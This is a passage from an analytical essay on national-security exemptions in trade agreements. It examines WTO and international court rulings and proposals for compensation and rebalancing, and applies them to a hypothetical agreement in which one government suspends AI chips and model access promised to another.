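With the first set of numbers, *δ* must now be at least 1/(1 + *q* − 2*f*). If B notices abuse a quarter of the time and wrongly suspects an honest A one time in eight, the threshold is 1, and no government that discounts the future at all can meet it. False suspicion raises the threshold because a government that expects to be punished anyway has little reason to behave.

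Speekenbrink's example of Dutch farming shows how easily such disagreements arise. A government that remembered wartime hunger could see growing its own food as a matter of essential security, while the countries that sold it grain could call that protectionism, and both could be sincere.

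## The case for review by a tribunal

When two governments sincerely disagree about what security requires, neither is well placed to decide for both. The legal maxim that nobody should judge their own cause does not presume bad faith. Officials who invoke a security exemption when they are short of chips and also worried about a hostile army may not know which concern motivated them. An outsider can at least ask whether the army alone would have been enough reason to invoke it.

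### A promise that depends on the promisor

A promise to deliver goods "unless I decide otherwise" gives the buyer nothing to rely on. Civil lawyers call such a term a potestative condition, and many civil codes treat a promise that depends on one as void. In the WTO's *Russia* (2019), the first panel report to interpret Article XXI, the panellists used this concept to argue against the widest reading of the security exemption. They thought a trading system meant to give its members security and predictability could not let a member's duties depend on its will alone.

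The list of permitted circumstances also supports review by a tribunal. Article XXI(b) could have ended at "essential security interests", but it goes on to name fissionable materials, arms traffic and emergencies. The panel asked what use these limits would have if the government invoking the article could decide for itself whether it had met them.

Some of the drafting history also supports review by a tribunal. In 1947, American officials disagreed about who should interpret the exemption, and their delegation voted on the question. The War Department's representative wanted each member to interpret the exemption for itself, without being subject to the Charter's disputes procedure. Another proposal would have covered any action that a member considered "to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, so that the member judged both points. The delegation rejected both proposals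 and kept the older phrase "relating to", which let the member judge only necessity. One delegate said it would be better to abandon the Charter than to give every country a legal escape from it. However, early drafts let some security disputes go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, and the negotiators deleted that clause in July 1947, which counts against the argument for review.

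Weaker parties have the most to gain from review. A small customer of a dominant chip supplier has little to retaliate with, but it can win before a tribunal if it has the better argument. Qatar used the WTO's procedure against Saudi Arabia, and Switzerland and Norway used it against the United States. Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception under Article XXI(b)(iii)*, argue that only binding dispute settlement can make governments use such exemptions correctly. Van den Bossche sat on the WTO's Appellate Body for ten years, so he is defending an institution he served. But they also quote a 2006 letter in which Democratic members of the US House of Representatives argued that powerful countries need limits on these exemptions too. The members asked what would stop other countries from using their own security exemptions to block American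 exports if the United States could define its own.

A tribunal could also make restraint work better, even if nobody enforced its rulings. In the repeated game between A and B, restraint failed when B noticed abuse a quarter of the time and wrongly suspected an honest A one time in eight. Suppose that a tribunal's findings raise the first probability to three quarters and cut the second to one in twenty. The weight that A must put on next year's earnings then falls from 1 to

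1/(1 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.61.

These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative. They hold only if the tribunal can usually tell abuse from honest use, which depends on the test it applies.

### The test in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

From 2016, Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to detour through Belarus, under seal and with registration cards, and it barred some goods from crossing. When Ukraine complained, Russia answered that the panel could not review these measures because Russia had invoked Article XXI. The United States, a third party, first argued that the panel had no authority to review the invocation. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but argued that the law offered no criteria for judging such a claim.

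The WTO panel disagreed with both governments. It held that a tribunal may determine its own jurisdiction and noted that the WTO's dispute rules contain no special procedure for security claims. It then analyzed the article in three steps.

The tribunal first decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It read "emergency in international relations" to mean a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A political or economic quarrel qualifies only if it gives rise to defence or military interests, or to a need to maintain law and public order. The government must also have acted during the emergency.

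Russia would not name its emergency and instead put a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest in a neighbouring country, a border out of control, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how hypothetical this was, the Russian representative pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted that this identified the emergency well enough. For proof it used public facts, namely two UN General Assembly resolutions, the second of which recognised an armed conflict, and the sanctions that other countries had imposed on Russia. It considered who was responsible for the conflict irrelevant, so a government can rely on an emergency that it started.

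The panel understood an *essential security interest* as protecting a state's territory and people from external threats and maintaining order at home. Each government may decide what this requires in its own situation, but it must decide in good faith, a duty that underlies every treaty. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as security, and it must describe its security interest well enough to show that it is genuine.

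The further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious the government's security interest is, and the more specifically the government must explain it. When shells are landing near a border, a hint is enough. The panel found Russia's account "minimally satisfactory" despite its "allusiveness", because the situation was very close to war. A government that cited a long rivalry over AI would presumably have to explain which military capability it feared, in whose hands, and how the suspended chips would contribute to it.

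In the last step, the panel would reject the measures only if they were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them for its security. Ukraine said that Russia was punishing it for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that the 2016 measures were a direct response to that agreement but called this "only a partial explanation", since Ukraine's turn towards the EU was itself part of the events that led to the emergency. A commercial or political motive therefore does not defeat a claim if a security motive is also plausible. The panel let Russia decide whether the measures were necessary and ruled in its favour.

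A plausibility test partly answers the objection that a judge who cannot see the intelligence might do great harm. The panel decides whether the government's account could be true, without estimating how likely the government is to be lying. This standard is close to the 1 per cent threshold in the chip example.

### Governments that failed it

The United States lost at the first step. In March 2018 it imposed additional duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The Commerce Department had reported that imports were weakening the economy and that a shrinking industry might be unable to supply the country in a future emergency. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* (Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, 2024) recounts that steel mills were running at under 75 per cent of capacity and aluminium smelters at under 45 per cent, and that the administration wanted both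 above 80. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint, and the same three panellists wrote four nearly identical reports.

The United States argued that a worldwide glut of steel, which it blamed mainly on China, was an emergency in international relations. The panel answered that an emergency must affect relations between states as gravely as war does. It set aside the evidence about American mills and smelters because that evidence described a domestic situation. The United States had also cited statements of concern about excess capacity from the G7 and the chair of a meeting of OECD ministers, but the panel noted in the China report (WTO, 2022) that the glut was one of many topics in those documents. The panel did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or emergency, and it recommended that the country bring the duties into line with its obligations.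 An American trade official replied that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" such decisions, Third World Network reported.

The United States lost a second case within two weeks. After China tightened its control over Hong Kong, the United States had required goods from the city to be marked "China". This panel doubted that an emergency must always involve military interests, but it required a breakdown, or near breakdown, in relations between states. It found none, because the United States had restricted only selected parts of its dealings with Hong Kong. The American ambassador objected that a government should not have to sever relations before it may protect itself. Her objection has merit, because under this reading a government that responds narrowly weakens its own case. A country that suspends one shipment of chips but continues the rest of its trade would look less threatened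 than one that cuts off everything.

Saudi Arabia passed the test for one measure and failed it for another. In June 2017 it broke off relations with Qatar. Meanwhile, a pirate channel called beoutQ was rebroadcasting sports coverage that belonged to beIN, a Qatari company. Qatar complained that Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring the Saudi lawyers it needed to sue, and that the Saudi authorities had not prosecuted beoutQ. In 2020 a panel accepted that the complete break in relations was an emergency, and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client served the stated aim of ending all dealings between Saudis and Qataris. But as Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues put it, the panel saw no relationship between that aim and the failure to prosecute. Prosecuting a pirate requires no dealings with Qataris, and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries.

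| Situation the government relied on | Was it an emergency? | How precisely did the government have to state its interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia (2019): armed conflict with a neighbour | Yes | Allusions were enough |
| Saudi Arabia (2020): all diplomatic and economic relations cut | Yes | A general account of the threat was enough |
| United States, marking of Hong Kong goods (2022): political quarrel while trade continued | No | The panel did not reach this step |
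| United States, steel and aluminium (2022): worldwide glut and weak domestic industry | No | The panel did not reach this step |

The Russian report calls for governments to explain themselves more precisely when an emergency is far from armed conflict, but no panel in these disputes had to demand that precision. The governments in the first two rows were close enough to conflict that they could say little, and the United States lost before its explanation mattered. A dispute over AI chips would probably fall between these cases, so the precision of the government's explanation would matter.

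### Courts outside trade

The ICJ reviewed a security exemption long before the WTO did. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it examined a 1956 friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The judges noted that the treaty, unlike Article XXI, lacked the words "it considers", and concluded that necessity was not purely a matter for the government's own judgment. The United States had criticised Nicaragua's policies for four years before President Reagan declared a trade embargo in May 1985, and the judges saw no evidence of how those policies had become a threat to essential US security interests that month. They held that the embargo was not necessary and rejected the same defence for the mining of Nicaragua's ports.

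*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a treaty in which the two countries agreed to help each other's criminal investigations, but either could refuse if it considered that helping was likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France withheld its file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti because the file contained intelligence documents throughout. The ICJ accepted that the clause gave France very wide discretion but held that France still had to use it in good faith. The court considered the French investigating judge's reasons and found that they fell within the clause. France lost on a smaller point, because the treaty required a government to give reasons for any refusal and France's letter to Djibouti gave none. The court declared that France had breached this duty but did not order it to hand over the file.

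The two cases show that the wording of an AI agreement's security exemption affects what a tribunal can review. If the clause omits "it considers", a tribunal can examine whether a measure was necessary. Even if the clause includes those words, the tribunal can still examine good faith, and it can enforce a separate duty to give reasons without reviewing the security judgment.

The EU Court of Justice goes further than the ICJ or the WTO's panels by requiring governments to prove that their security measures are necessary. It does this even though Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, whose wording closely resembles Article XXI, lets a member state take such measures "as it considers necessary" for its essential security in connection with the arms trade. In 1999 the court ruled against Spain, which had exempted arms imports from value-added tax for the sake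 of its armed forces. It noted that nearly all of the tax would have gone back to the Spanish treasury. Ten years later it ruled against Finland, which had not paid customs duties on imported military equipment, and said that a state could not escape its obligations merely by referring to its security interests.

The European Court of Human Rights applies a clause that also resembles the WTO's. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights in time of war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the judges accepted that Britain faced such an emergency after the attacks of September 2001. They still ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects, because British citizens posed a similar threat and the government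 had not detained them indefinitely. The court deferred to the government on whether an emergency existed but reviewed the response strictly, which is roughly the reverse of the WTO's approach.

These courts can review security exemptions because of institutions that an AI agreement would have to create. EU members accept the EU court's jurisdiction when they join, and states that ratify the European Convention on Human Rights accept the Strasbourg court's. The EU court can fine a government that ignores it, national judges regularly apply its rulings, and members rarely want to leave the Union over one ruling they dislike. Individuals and companies can bring some of the cases, so those claims don't depend on a government's willingness to challenge an ally. Even the ICJ needs states' consent. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, that consent came from earlier American acceptances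 of jurisdiction, and in Djibouti's case against France, France agreed after Djibouti had applied. The Council of Europe's AI convention offers arbitration only if both sides agree, and most agreements about chips and models create no duty that a court could apply.

Speed also matters. The ICJ and the European courts can order a government to hold off while a case is pending, but WTO panels cannot. The panel report in the Russian case came out almost 31 months after Ukraine asked for consultations. A case that long would outlast B's agreement in the chip example, which had nine months left.

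### Evidence that a government will not show

When Ukraine demanded an explanation, Russia relied on Article XXI(a), the paragraph on withholding information. Ukraine replied that a right to silence cannot relieve a government of its burden of proof, and the panel decided the case without settling the point. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues question whether a panel can draw conclusions from a silence that the treaty permits, if governments now invoke paragraph (a) routinely. The ICJ faced a similar difficulty in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), when Britain withheld naval orders as secret. The court declined to infer anything from the refusal beyond what the events showed.

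One way to handle secret evidence is to let the judge see it while withholding it from the other side. The second *Kadi* judgment (2013) concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because it suspected him of backing terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice said that judges may examine confidential evidence and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the authorities refuse to hand the evidence over, the judges decide on the material they have. The authorities lost because that material did not support their stated reasons. British law uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret file and argue for the suspect but may not discuss it with him. In *A and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights held that this is fair only if the suspect knows enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions.

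Closed procedures of this kind work poorly in disputes between states. A British judge who reads a British intelligence file serves the same state as the agency that wrote it. An international panel consists mostly of foreigners, and a government that fears a leak to a hostile army will hesitate to brief them. A single expert whom both governments trust might inspect the file and report only whether it supports the claim, but the governments would have to choose that expert before any dispute arose.

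Another answer is for a tribunal to review the government's reasons without examining the evidence behind them, as the ICJ did for France. The tribunal can check whether the government gave a reason, whether the reason falls within the clause, and whether it is consistent with public facts. This catches carelessness and contradiction, but it will miss a false reason written by a competent lawyer. Still, the tribunals that ruled against the United States on the Nicaraguan embargo and on steel did not need secret evidence, because the American government's public conduct and reports were enough.

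Saudi Arabia declined to engage with Qatar's facts or arguments at all. The panel checked Qatar's evidence by questioning Qatar and then ruled. Silence may protect a government's secrets, but it leaves the panel with only the other side's account.

### How much the deference leaves

If a hint satisfies the second step and plausibility satisfies the third, review may do little to restrain a determined government. *Separating the Political from the Economic* calls the panel's assessment of the Russian measures circular, although it concludes that the findings fit the legal design of the article. The panel took Russia's security interests to be evident from the emergency. It then found the measures plausible largely because they restricted trade across the border that the emergency affected, so almost any restriction on Ukraine would have passed.

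The outcomes are less one-sided than this suggests. Only Russia won outright in the four groups of disputes in the table. But the finding on the emergency decided nearly all of the outcomes. Only one measure, Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute, was rejected as implausible, and Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues attribute this largely to how Saudi Arabia argued its case. The measure might have survived if Saudi Arabia had stated a different aim.

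Their own complaint is that panels ask *when* a government may act and hardly ever *how*. "National security" covers aims that call for different tools. If a country wants its steel mills to produce more in case of war, a subsidy serves it better than a tariff, because its factories can go on buying foreign steel at the world price. If it wants to depend less on imports, a tariff is better, because it raises domestic production and discourages foreign purchases at the same time. Suppose that domestic producers supply *p*/2 units at price *p* and that buyers want *a* − *p*/2. At a world price *w*, a tariff of *t* leaves imports of

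*a* − *w* − *t*,

while a subsidy of *s* per unit to domestic producers leaves

*a* − *w* − *s*/2.

If the steel panel had asked what the United States wanted to protect, the government would have had to choose an aim and show how its duties served that aim. Running the mills above 80 per cent of capacity sounds more like a case for subsidies than for duties, although a subsidy would have to be twice as large as the duties to cut imports by the same amount.

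The proposal has attractions for AI. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues doubt that the present test could handle restrictions on sensitive exports to a country that the exporter calls a systemic rival, and chips are an obvious example. The rivalry may be serious but still too peaceful to satisfy the test's first step. A tribunal that examined how well the measure fits its aim could avoid an all-or-nothing ruling on whether two great powers are in a state of emergency.

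Article XXI lets a government take action "which it considers necessary", and those words must have some effect. A panel that rejects a tariff because a subsidy would have been cheaper has started to judge necessity itself. The proposed standard is milder and requires only that a measure contribute to its stated objective. That is defensible under the present wording, and some of the worst cases would have failed it. Anything stricter belongs in a new clause, which the governments with the most chips to offer would be the least likely to sign.

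### The two letters from A

The test can be applied to A and B's agreement, assuming the agreement names a tribunal and its security clause copies Article XXI. A has suspended 4,000 of the 10,000 promised chips for nine months.

In one version, A can document a diversion. It has been exchanging fire with a third country, C, for a year, and the UN General Assembly has condemned the fighting. In its letter to B, A names a laboratory that rents 400 of the chips, and it encloses usage records that trace the work to a design office of C's army. The tribunal would find an emergency from public facts alone. A's relations with B are friendly, but the wording of Article XXI does not require the emergency to involve the country the measure harms. Because B is not the enemy, A has to say more than Russia did about what it is protecting, and it can do so with the records, without exposing an agent. Cutting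 off the laboratory is a plausible response.

The other 3,600 chips are harder. They account for

3,600 × 9 × 730 × 2 dollars ≈ 47.3 million dollars

of B's 52.6 million dollar loss. A will say that C's army could simply move to another data centre in B, and that is plausible. Under the test from the Russian case, the tribunal would then leave the number to A, and B would lose on all 4,000. A tribunal that could ask whether A went further than the situation strictly required, as the Strasbourg judges can, might order A to restore the 3,600. B's best hope under the weaker test is to treat the two groups of chips as separate measures, as in the Saudi case, and to show that most of them run weather forecasts in places that the laboratory cannot reach.

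In the other version there is no fighting, and A writes only that "national security" requires the suspension. The tribunal would look for an emergency in the public record and find two governments that trade normally and hold no grievance. A would lose at the first step, as the United States did over steel, without the tribunal needing to see any classified material. If A sent the same letter while it was fighting C, it would pass that step but would then have to explain what chips in B have to do with the war. If it pleaded secrecy under paragraph (a), the tribunal would face the question that the Russian panel left open.

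A government that plans to cheat will send the longer letter too, but it has to name a laboratory and a number of chips in it, and B can send an inspector to the laboratory.

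## The case for compensation instead of a verdict

A tribunal that reads A's letter may still get the answer wrong, because the same action can pursue essential security or protect domestic firms, as Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues observe. Supporters of compensation would have the government that invokes the exemption compensate its partner for its losses, without asking for a ruling.

The idea goes back to Leddy, the American delegate in the 1947 debate. Maruyama and Wolff quote a working party that put it in writing in January 1948, while reviewing the ITO's disputes procedure. The working party said that a security measure might be "entirely consistent with the Charter" and still take away benefits that other members were counting on. Those members should then be able to complain about the lost benefits, but not about the measure itself.

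### Three ways around a verdict

If a government loses a WTO case and keeps its measure anyway, the winner may retaliate in proportion to the harm. Maruyama and Wolff estimate that reaching this point takes three to five years, including hearings, an appeal, a period for compliance and arbitration over the amount of retaliation. They discuss three ways to avoid the litigation.

The first is an opt-out, under which a member would withdraw from dispute settlement for security cases only. Nobody could challenge its use of the exemption, and it could not challenge anyone else's. The opt-out comes with no remedy, so nobody would measure the loss. Maruyama and Wolff advise against it because they expect injured governments to treat it as an invitation to retaliate as much as they please.

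Maruyama and Wolff find a revised non-violation claim more promising. The injured member would file the claim, and the WTO's Director-General would immediately appoint a panel, which would have 60 days to reach a preliminary finding. The panel would decide whether the measure had harmed the member's trade and by how much, without considering the security reasons for it. Maruyama and Wolff think the panel will almost always find harm. The two governments would then negotiate compensation, and if they could not agree, the injured member could suspend *concessions* (market-opening promises, such as a lower tariff) of equal value. Relief would run from the date of the preliminary finding, so the other government would gain little by delaying the rest of the process.

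Automatic rebalancing lets the injured member act before any panel does. Maruyama and Wolff borrow it from GATT Article XXVIII, which allows a member to take back a tariff promise it can no longer keep. That member must notify the others and negotiate over lower tariffs elsewhere. If the talks fail, the others may raise their own tariffs on an equal amount of trade. In a security case, the two sides would have perhaps 60 days to agree on compensation. After that, the injured government would calculate its loss and withdraw concessions of equal value without asking permission. A panel would be involved only if the invoking government thought the response excessive, and it would rule only on the amount.

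Under a non-violation claim, B needs the ruling, and A can block it with an appeal into the void as long as the Appellate Body has no members. Automatic rebalancing lets B act without waiting for a ruling, so A is the one that needs it and is hurt by delay.

Neither procedure requires a treaty amendment. Maruyama and Wolff suggest that a group of members could promise, before any of them invokes the exemption, not to object when an injured partner rebalances.

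### Borrowing from safeguard tariffs

Lester and Zhu (2019), in *A Proposal for “Rebalancing” to Deal with “National Security” Trade Restrictions*, based a similar design on safeguards, the temporary tariffs or quotas that protect a domestic industry from a surge of imports. A government that imposes a safeguard admits that it is going back on a promise, so its partners don't need a panel to establish that, and in some circumstances they can rebalance almost immediately. Lester and Zhu treat security measures the same way, because a government that invokes security rarely denies the breach and will not withdraw the measure whatever a panel finds.

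The proposed timetable favours governments that are open about their measures. If a government notified and explained its measure, its partners would have to wait six months to a year before rebalancing. If it kept quiet and cited security only after being sued, they could rebalance at once. The government would also have to name three products or services on which it would consider opening its market in return. A new WTO committee on national security measures would discuss both the measure and the proposed response.

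The grace period suits steel better than compute, because a steel tariff may last for years, while a one-year chip agreement could end before B was allowed to respond. An AI agreement with the same grace period would also have to let B recover the losses it suffered during that period.

Lester and Zhu's own figures also show that a right to compensation can fall out of use. Governments agreed or offered compensation for safeguards ten times in the 1950s and eight times in the 1960s, then once in the 1970s and once between 1980 and 1987. Tariffs had fallen so far that a government using a safeguard had few tariff cuts left to offer. Lester and Zhu would therefore let governments also offer compensation in services, where most countries have promised little so far and have more to give.

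| Design | Who acts | When the injured party can respond | Who measures the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | A member leaves dispute settlement for security cases | No agreed right to respond | Nobody |
| Revised non-violation claim | The injured member files, and the Director-General appoints a panel | After a 60-day finding and failed talks | The panel |
| Automatic rebalancing | The invoking member notifies, and the injured member withdraws concessions | After about 60 days of failed talks | The injured member, subject to a panel if challenged |
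| Lester and Zhu's safeguard model | The invoking member notifies and names three products or services | At once if there was no notice, otherwise after six months to a year | The two governments in negotiation, with a committee looking on |

### Whether existing non-violation claims would work

The United States has argued that non-violation claims already give WTO members the remedy they need. *Non-Violation Claims Against National Security Measures* (2019) reproduces a statement in which it made this argument to a WTO panel, in a dispute between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2023 it suggested such a claim to Norway and Switzerland, which had just won their cases against U.S. steel duties.

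*Straight to Rebalancing?*, by Emilie Kerstens and William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies three legal obstacles. One is that a complainant must show that it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. This is hard to show because the security exemption was already in the treaty and the American law behind the steel duties already existed. Kerstens and Reinsch give this as a main reason why no non-violation claim had succeeded at the WTO.

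The remedy is also uncertain. For these claims, the WTO's rules provide for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and do not mention retaliation. Simon Lester thinks this excludes retaliation, but Nicholas Lamp, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, thinks a complainant could still obtain it through other articles.

The last obstacle, and the most awkward for the United States, is that the procedure applies only if a panel determines that the measure does *not* conflict with the rules. The panel would therefore have to decide the question that the United States wants to keep from it. Under the American proposal of March 2026, a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exemption, and it is unclear whether that note would count as the required determination.

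Lester, replying to Maruyama and Wolff in *Opt Outs, NVNI, or Automatic Rebalancing for National Security Disputes*, would welcome a non-violation claim with a lighter burden of proof and no test of what the complainant anticipated. But he fears that negotiators would get bogged down if they reopened the standard, and he prefers automatic rebalancing. Nakatomi (2024), in *Security Exceptions and WTO Reform*, a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, is closer to Maruyama and Wolff. He thinks the panels have been moving in a broadly sound direction, but he doubts that the United States will change its view or that losing governments will comply, so he calls compensation on non-violation grounds a realistic option to consider. He would also consider making the panel's ruling final. That would help with compensation too, since a government can appeal a compensation ruling into the void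 as easily as a security ruling.

These obstacles would not apply to an AI agreement. Its drafters could write that when one party invokes the security exemption, a party that loses benefits as a result may withdraw benefits of equal value, whether or not the invocation was justified or foreseeable.

### Notice, reasons and expiry dates

A government that refuses to pay compensation may still agree to follow a procedure. An agreement could require A to give notice of which chips it is suspending and until when, to state its reasons in writing, and to consult B. B might then offer to evict the suspect laboratory if A leaves the other chips running. A duty to give reasons can have legal force even where nobody reviews the security judgment, as Djibouti's partial win against France showed.

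An expiry date is probably the most useful of these rules, because it makes somebody in A decide again. If a suspension of 4,000 chips lapses after 90 days unless A renews it with a fresh letter, a forgotten or half-hearted measure costs B

4,000 × 2,160 hours × 2 dollars ≈ 17.3 million dollars

and then stops. Safeguards already work this way. WTO rules limit them to four years at first and eight in total. For security measures even the duty to inform is soft, since GATT members agreed in 1982 only that governments *should* tell one another about them as fully as possible.

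Duties to notify are weak when ignoring them has no consequences. In its March 2026 reform paper, the United States notes that by the last meeting of the WTO's subsidies committee in 2025, 113 members, more than two-thirds of the total, had not filed that year's subsidy notification. About half had not filed those for 2021 or 2023. The only penalty was naming and shaming. The United States proposes that a member that has failed to notify should first get a chance to correct the omission. If it does not, members harmed by the measure could respond immediately and in proportion to the harm. This is very close to Lester and Zhu's scheme for security measures.

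Peer review has a better record. Nakatomi describes how the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade, which deals with product standards, handles complaints. A member sends written questions about another's rule, the two governments talk informally, and if that fails the whole committee discusses the rule. Members raised 548 such concerns between 1995 and 2017, and only 15, less than 3 per cent, became formal disputes. The other 533 were not all successes, since a government may give up on a complaint. A regulator can also rewrite a labelling rule more easily than a defence ministry can admit that a suspension was too broad. Nakatomi would like to see this method tried on security measures, but stresses that it depends on members reporting their actions accurately.

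### What B could withdraw

The hypothetical agreement between A and B shows how a price would work. The two governments have renewed it for a second year, and this time A suspends the 4,000 chips on the first day, for the whole year. B loses

4,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 35 million chip-hours,

or about 70 million dollars at the assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour.

If A suspends only the 400 chips that the laboratory rents, it owes 7 million dollars. Suspending the other 3,600 would cost it 63 million more, so A has a reason to find out whether it needs to. Under the plausibility test of the Russian case, A could have suspended all 4,000 at no extra cost. Having to pay compensation therefore discourages unnecessary suspensions, partly as a strict necessity test would, without anyone having to judge necessity.

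B also needs a benefit it can withdraw. Besides opening its public contracts to A's cloud companies, B might host data centres for them, sell them cheap electricity or invest in them. The figures below show how much of each B would have to withdraw to cost A about 70 million dollars in a year. The rates are assumptions made for the calculation.

| What B withdraws | Assumption | Amount that costs A about 70 million dollars |
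|---|---|---|
| A discount on electricity | 2 cents per kilowatt-hour | The discount on 400 megawatts of constant use |
| The electricity itself | 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling included | 5.6 megawatts, enough for 4,000 chips |
| Investment | Replacement finance costs one percentage point more | 7 billion dollars of finance |
| Public contracts | A's companies keep 20 per cent as profit | 350 million dollars of contracts |
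| Sites for new data centres | None that would hold generally | Depends on what a site elsewhere costs and how long it takes to get |

The figure in the row on public contracts depends on a disputed choice of method. Trade arbitrators usually compare the value of the trade that each side loses, and on that measure B may close off contracts worth 70 million dollars. If they compared lost profit instead, B could close off five times as much. An agreement that didn't specify the method would invite a second dispute, and so would one that didn't say whether to use the rent on the day A signed or on the day it suspended the chips. Rents will often be higher on the second date, since a shortage is one of the more likely reasons for the suspension.

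Cutting off electricity is the response B could most easily take too far. On these assumptions, a 100-megawatt data centre runs about 71,000 chips, so cutting its power for a year would cost A's companies about 1.25 billion dollars, nearly 18 times B's loss. Sites and investments, by contrast, are slow to restore. If B cancels a lease and A gives back the chips a month later, B cannot easily give back the site.

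### A model with no substitute

B can price its missing chips because other suppliers rent out similar ones. If B exaggerates its loss, A can point to a supplier that would have provided them for less. A can't check B's claim this way when the loss is a frontier model that has no equal on the market.

Suppose that A promised B's cyber-defence agency the use of the best model for finding flaws in software. The agency pays 5 million dollars a year and runs the model on the programs that control the country's power grid. Then A withdraws access. The fee is a poor measure of B's loss, because B no longer pays it. B has lost the advantage of this model over the next best one. If the replacement misses flaws that would let an attacker do 1 billion dollars of damage, and the chance of such an attack within the year is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 million dollars. If the chance is 20 per cent,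 it is 200 million. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so an arbitrator who settled on 60 million would be guessing.

To prove even a rough figure, B would have to show the arbitrator, and perhaps A, where its grid is weak. Compensation appealed to governments partly because it kept intelligence out of the hearing. It does that in the chips case, but here it would protect only A's secrets.

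The loss also depends on how soon a rival releases an equally good model, which could be in four months or in two years. A cannot repair the damage by adding the lost months to the end of the agreement, because its model may no longer be ahead by then. Pre-release access is even harder to value, because nobody sells it. A government that loses it loses a few weeks' warning of what a new model can do.

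The two governments could fix the sum when they sign, for example at 10 million dollars for each month without access. Lawyers call this liquidated damages. The figure will turn out to be wrong, but neither side has to prove anything later. But B negotiates the sum while A is the only supplier, and A will push for a low number.

### Objections to a price

Rich governments could buy the right to abuse the exemption. If chips are so scarce that A's own developers would pay 5 dollars an hour for each, the 4,000 chips are worth 175 million dollars a year to those developers. A could take them, lose 70 million in concessions and come out 105 million ahead. CSIS warns that such a system would teach governments that "it is better to ask for forgiveness than permission", and favors keeping security measures under ordinary dispute settlement. Maruyama and Wolff answer that the temptation already exists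 and that governments that give in to it now face little more than their partners' disdain. This answer is fair when A wants the chips, but weaker when A wants B to change its foreign policy, because a great power may find 70 million dollars a year cheap for that, and B stands to lose its independence. A surcharge for bad faith would help, but a tribunal would have to find that A had acted in bad faith.

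Compensation may also hurt the wrong people. If B closes its public contracts to A's cloud companies, they lose business over a suspension that A's model developers asked for. This is unfair to the cloud companies, though it gives them a reason to lobby against the next suspension.

A government that acts from real need pays as much as one that cheats. Supporters of compensation reply that the payment is not a fine. A's population gets the extra safety, and it is hard to see why B's should pay for it. The price would also deter few serious measures. If the harm would be 5 billion dollars, as supposed earlier, suspending the chips is worth 70 million whenever A puts the chance of that harm above 1.4 per cent. The reply fails if B was at fault, for example because its officials knew whom the laboratory was working for and did nothing. Full compensation would then reward B's carelessness. An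 agreement could exclude from compensation any chips that A proves were misused, in this case the laboratory's 400, but someone would have to examine the proof.

Dependent partners may have nothing to withdraw. The governments that Lester and Zhu cite as retaliating against the American steel duties were Canada, China, the European Union, India, Mexico, Russia and Turkey. Antigua and Barbuda is a closer match for B. In 2007, after a dispute over online gambling, WTO arbitrators set its permitted retaliation at $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, and it appears never to have retaliated. A small country that shuts out A's cloud companies may leave its own ministries without software. Rebalancing therefore has the same weakness as restraint in the repeated game.

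A deposit would solve this better than a right to retaliate. A could lodge 70 million dollars with a neutral bank when it signs, and the bank would pay B for each month of missing chips without asking why they were missing. If A could otherwise earn 5 per cent on the money, the deposit costs it 3.5 million dollars a year, which is not much for a supplier that expects to deliver. B may still be too weak to insist on a deposit. Other parties to the agreement could instead withdraw benefits from A on B's behalf, if they were willing to quarrel with A over chips owed to B.

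Finally, compensation still requires some review, because somebody must judge whether the response is equal to the loss. Supporters of compensation accept this. Even under the American paper of December 2024, which IELP Blog quotes, other WTO members would help define "an appropriate rebalancing". For chips, the arbitrator would mostly need to know rental prices and how long the loss lasted. For the model that protected B's power grid, the arbitrator would need to know how likely an attack was and how much damage it would do, and would therefore still have to judge a security claim, in this case B's.

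## What happened to the trade exemption before and after tribunals ruled on it

Governments had Article XXI for about seventy years before a tribunal interpreted it. They seldom used the exemption in those years, which people who trust restraint cite in support of their view. People who want formal review point to how often governments have used it since.

### Nine discussions in forty years

The closest thing to an official count is a 1987 note on the article by GATT's secretariat. According to Voon's *The Security Exception in WTO Law*, GATT members had by then discussed one measure under the heading on arms and military supplies and eight under the heading on war and other emergencies, which together come to roughly one every four years. The note counts only measures that members discussed, so it leaves out any that a government took quietly.

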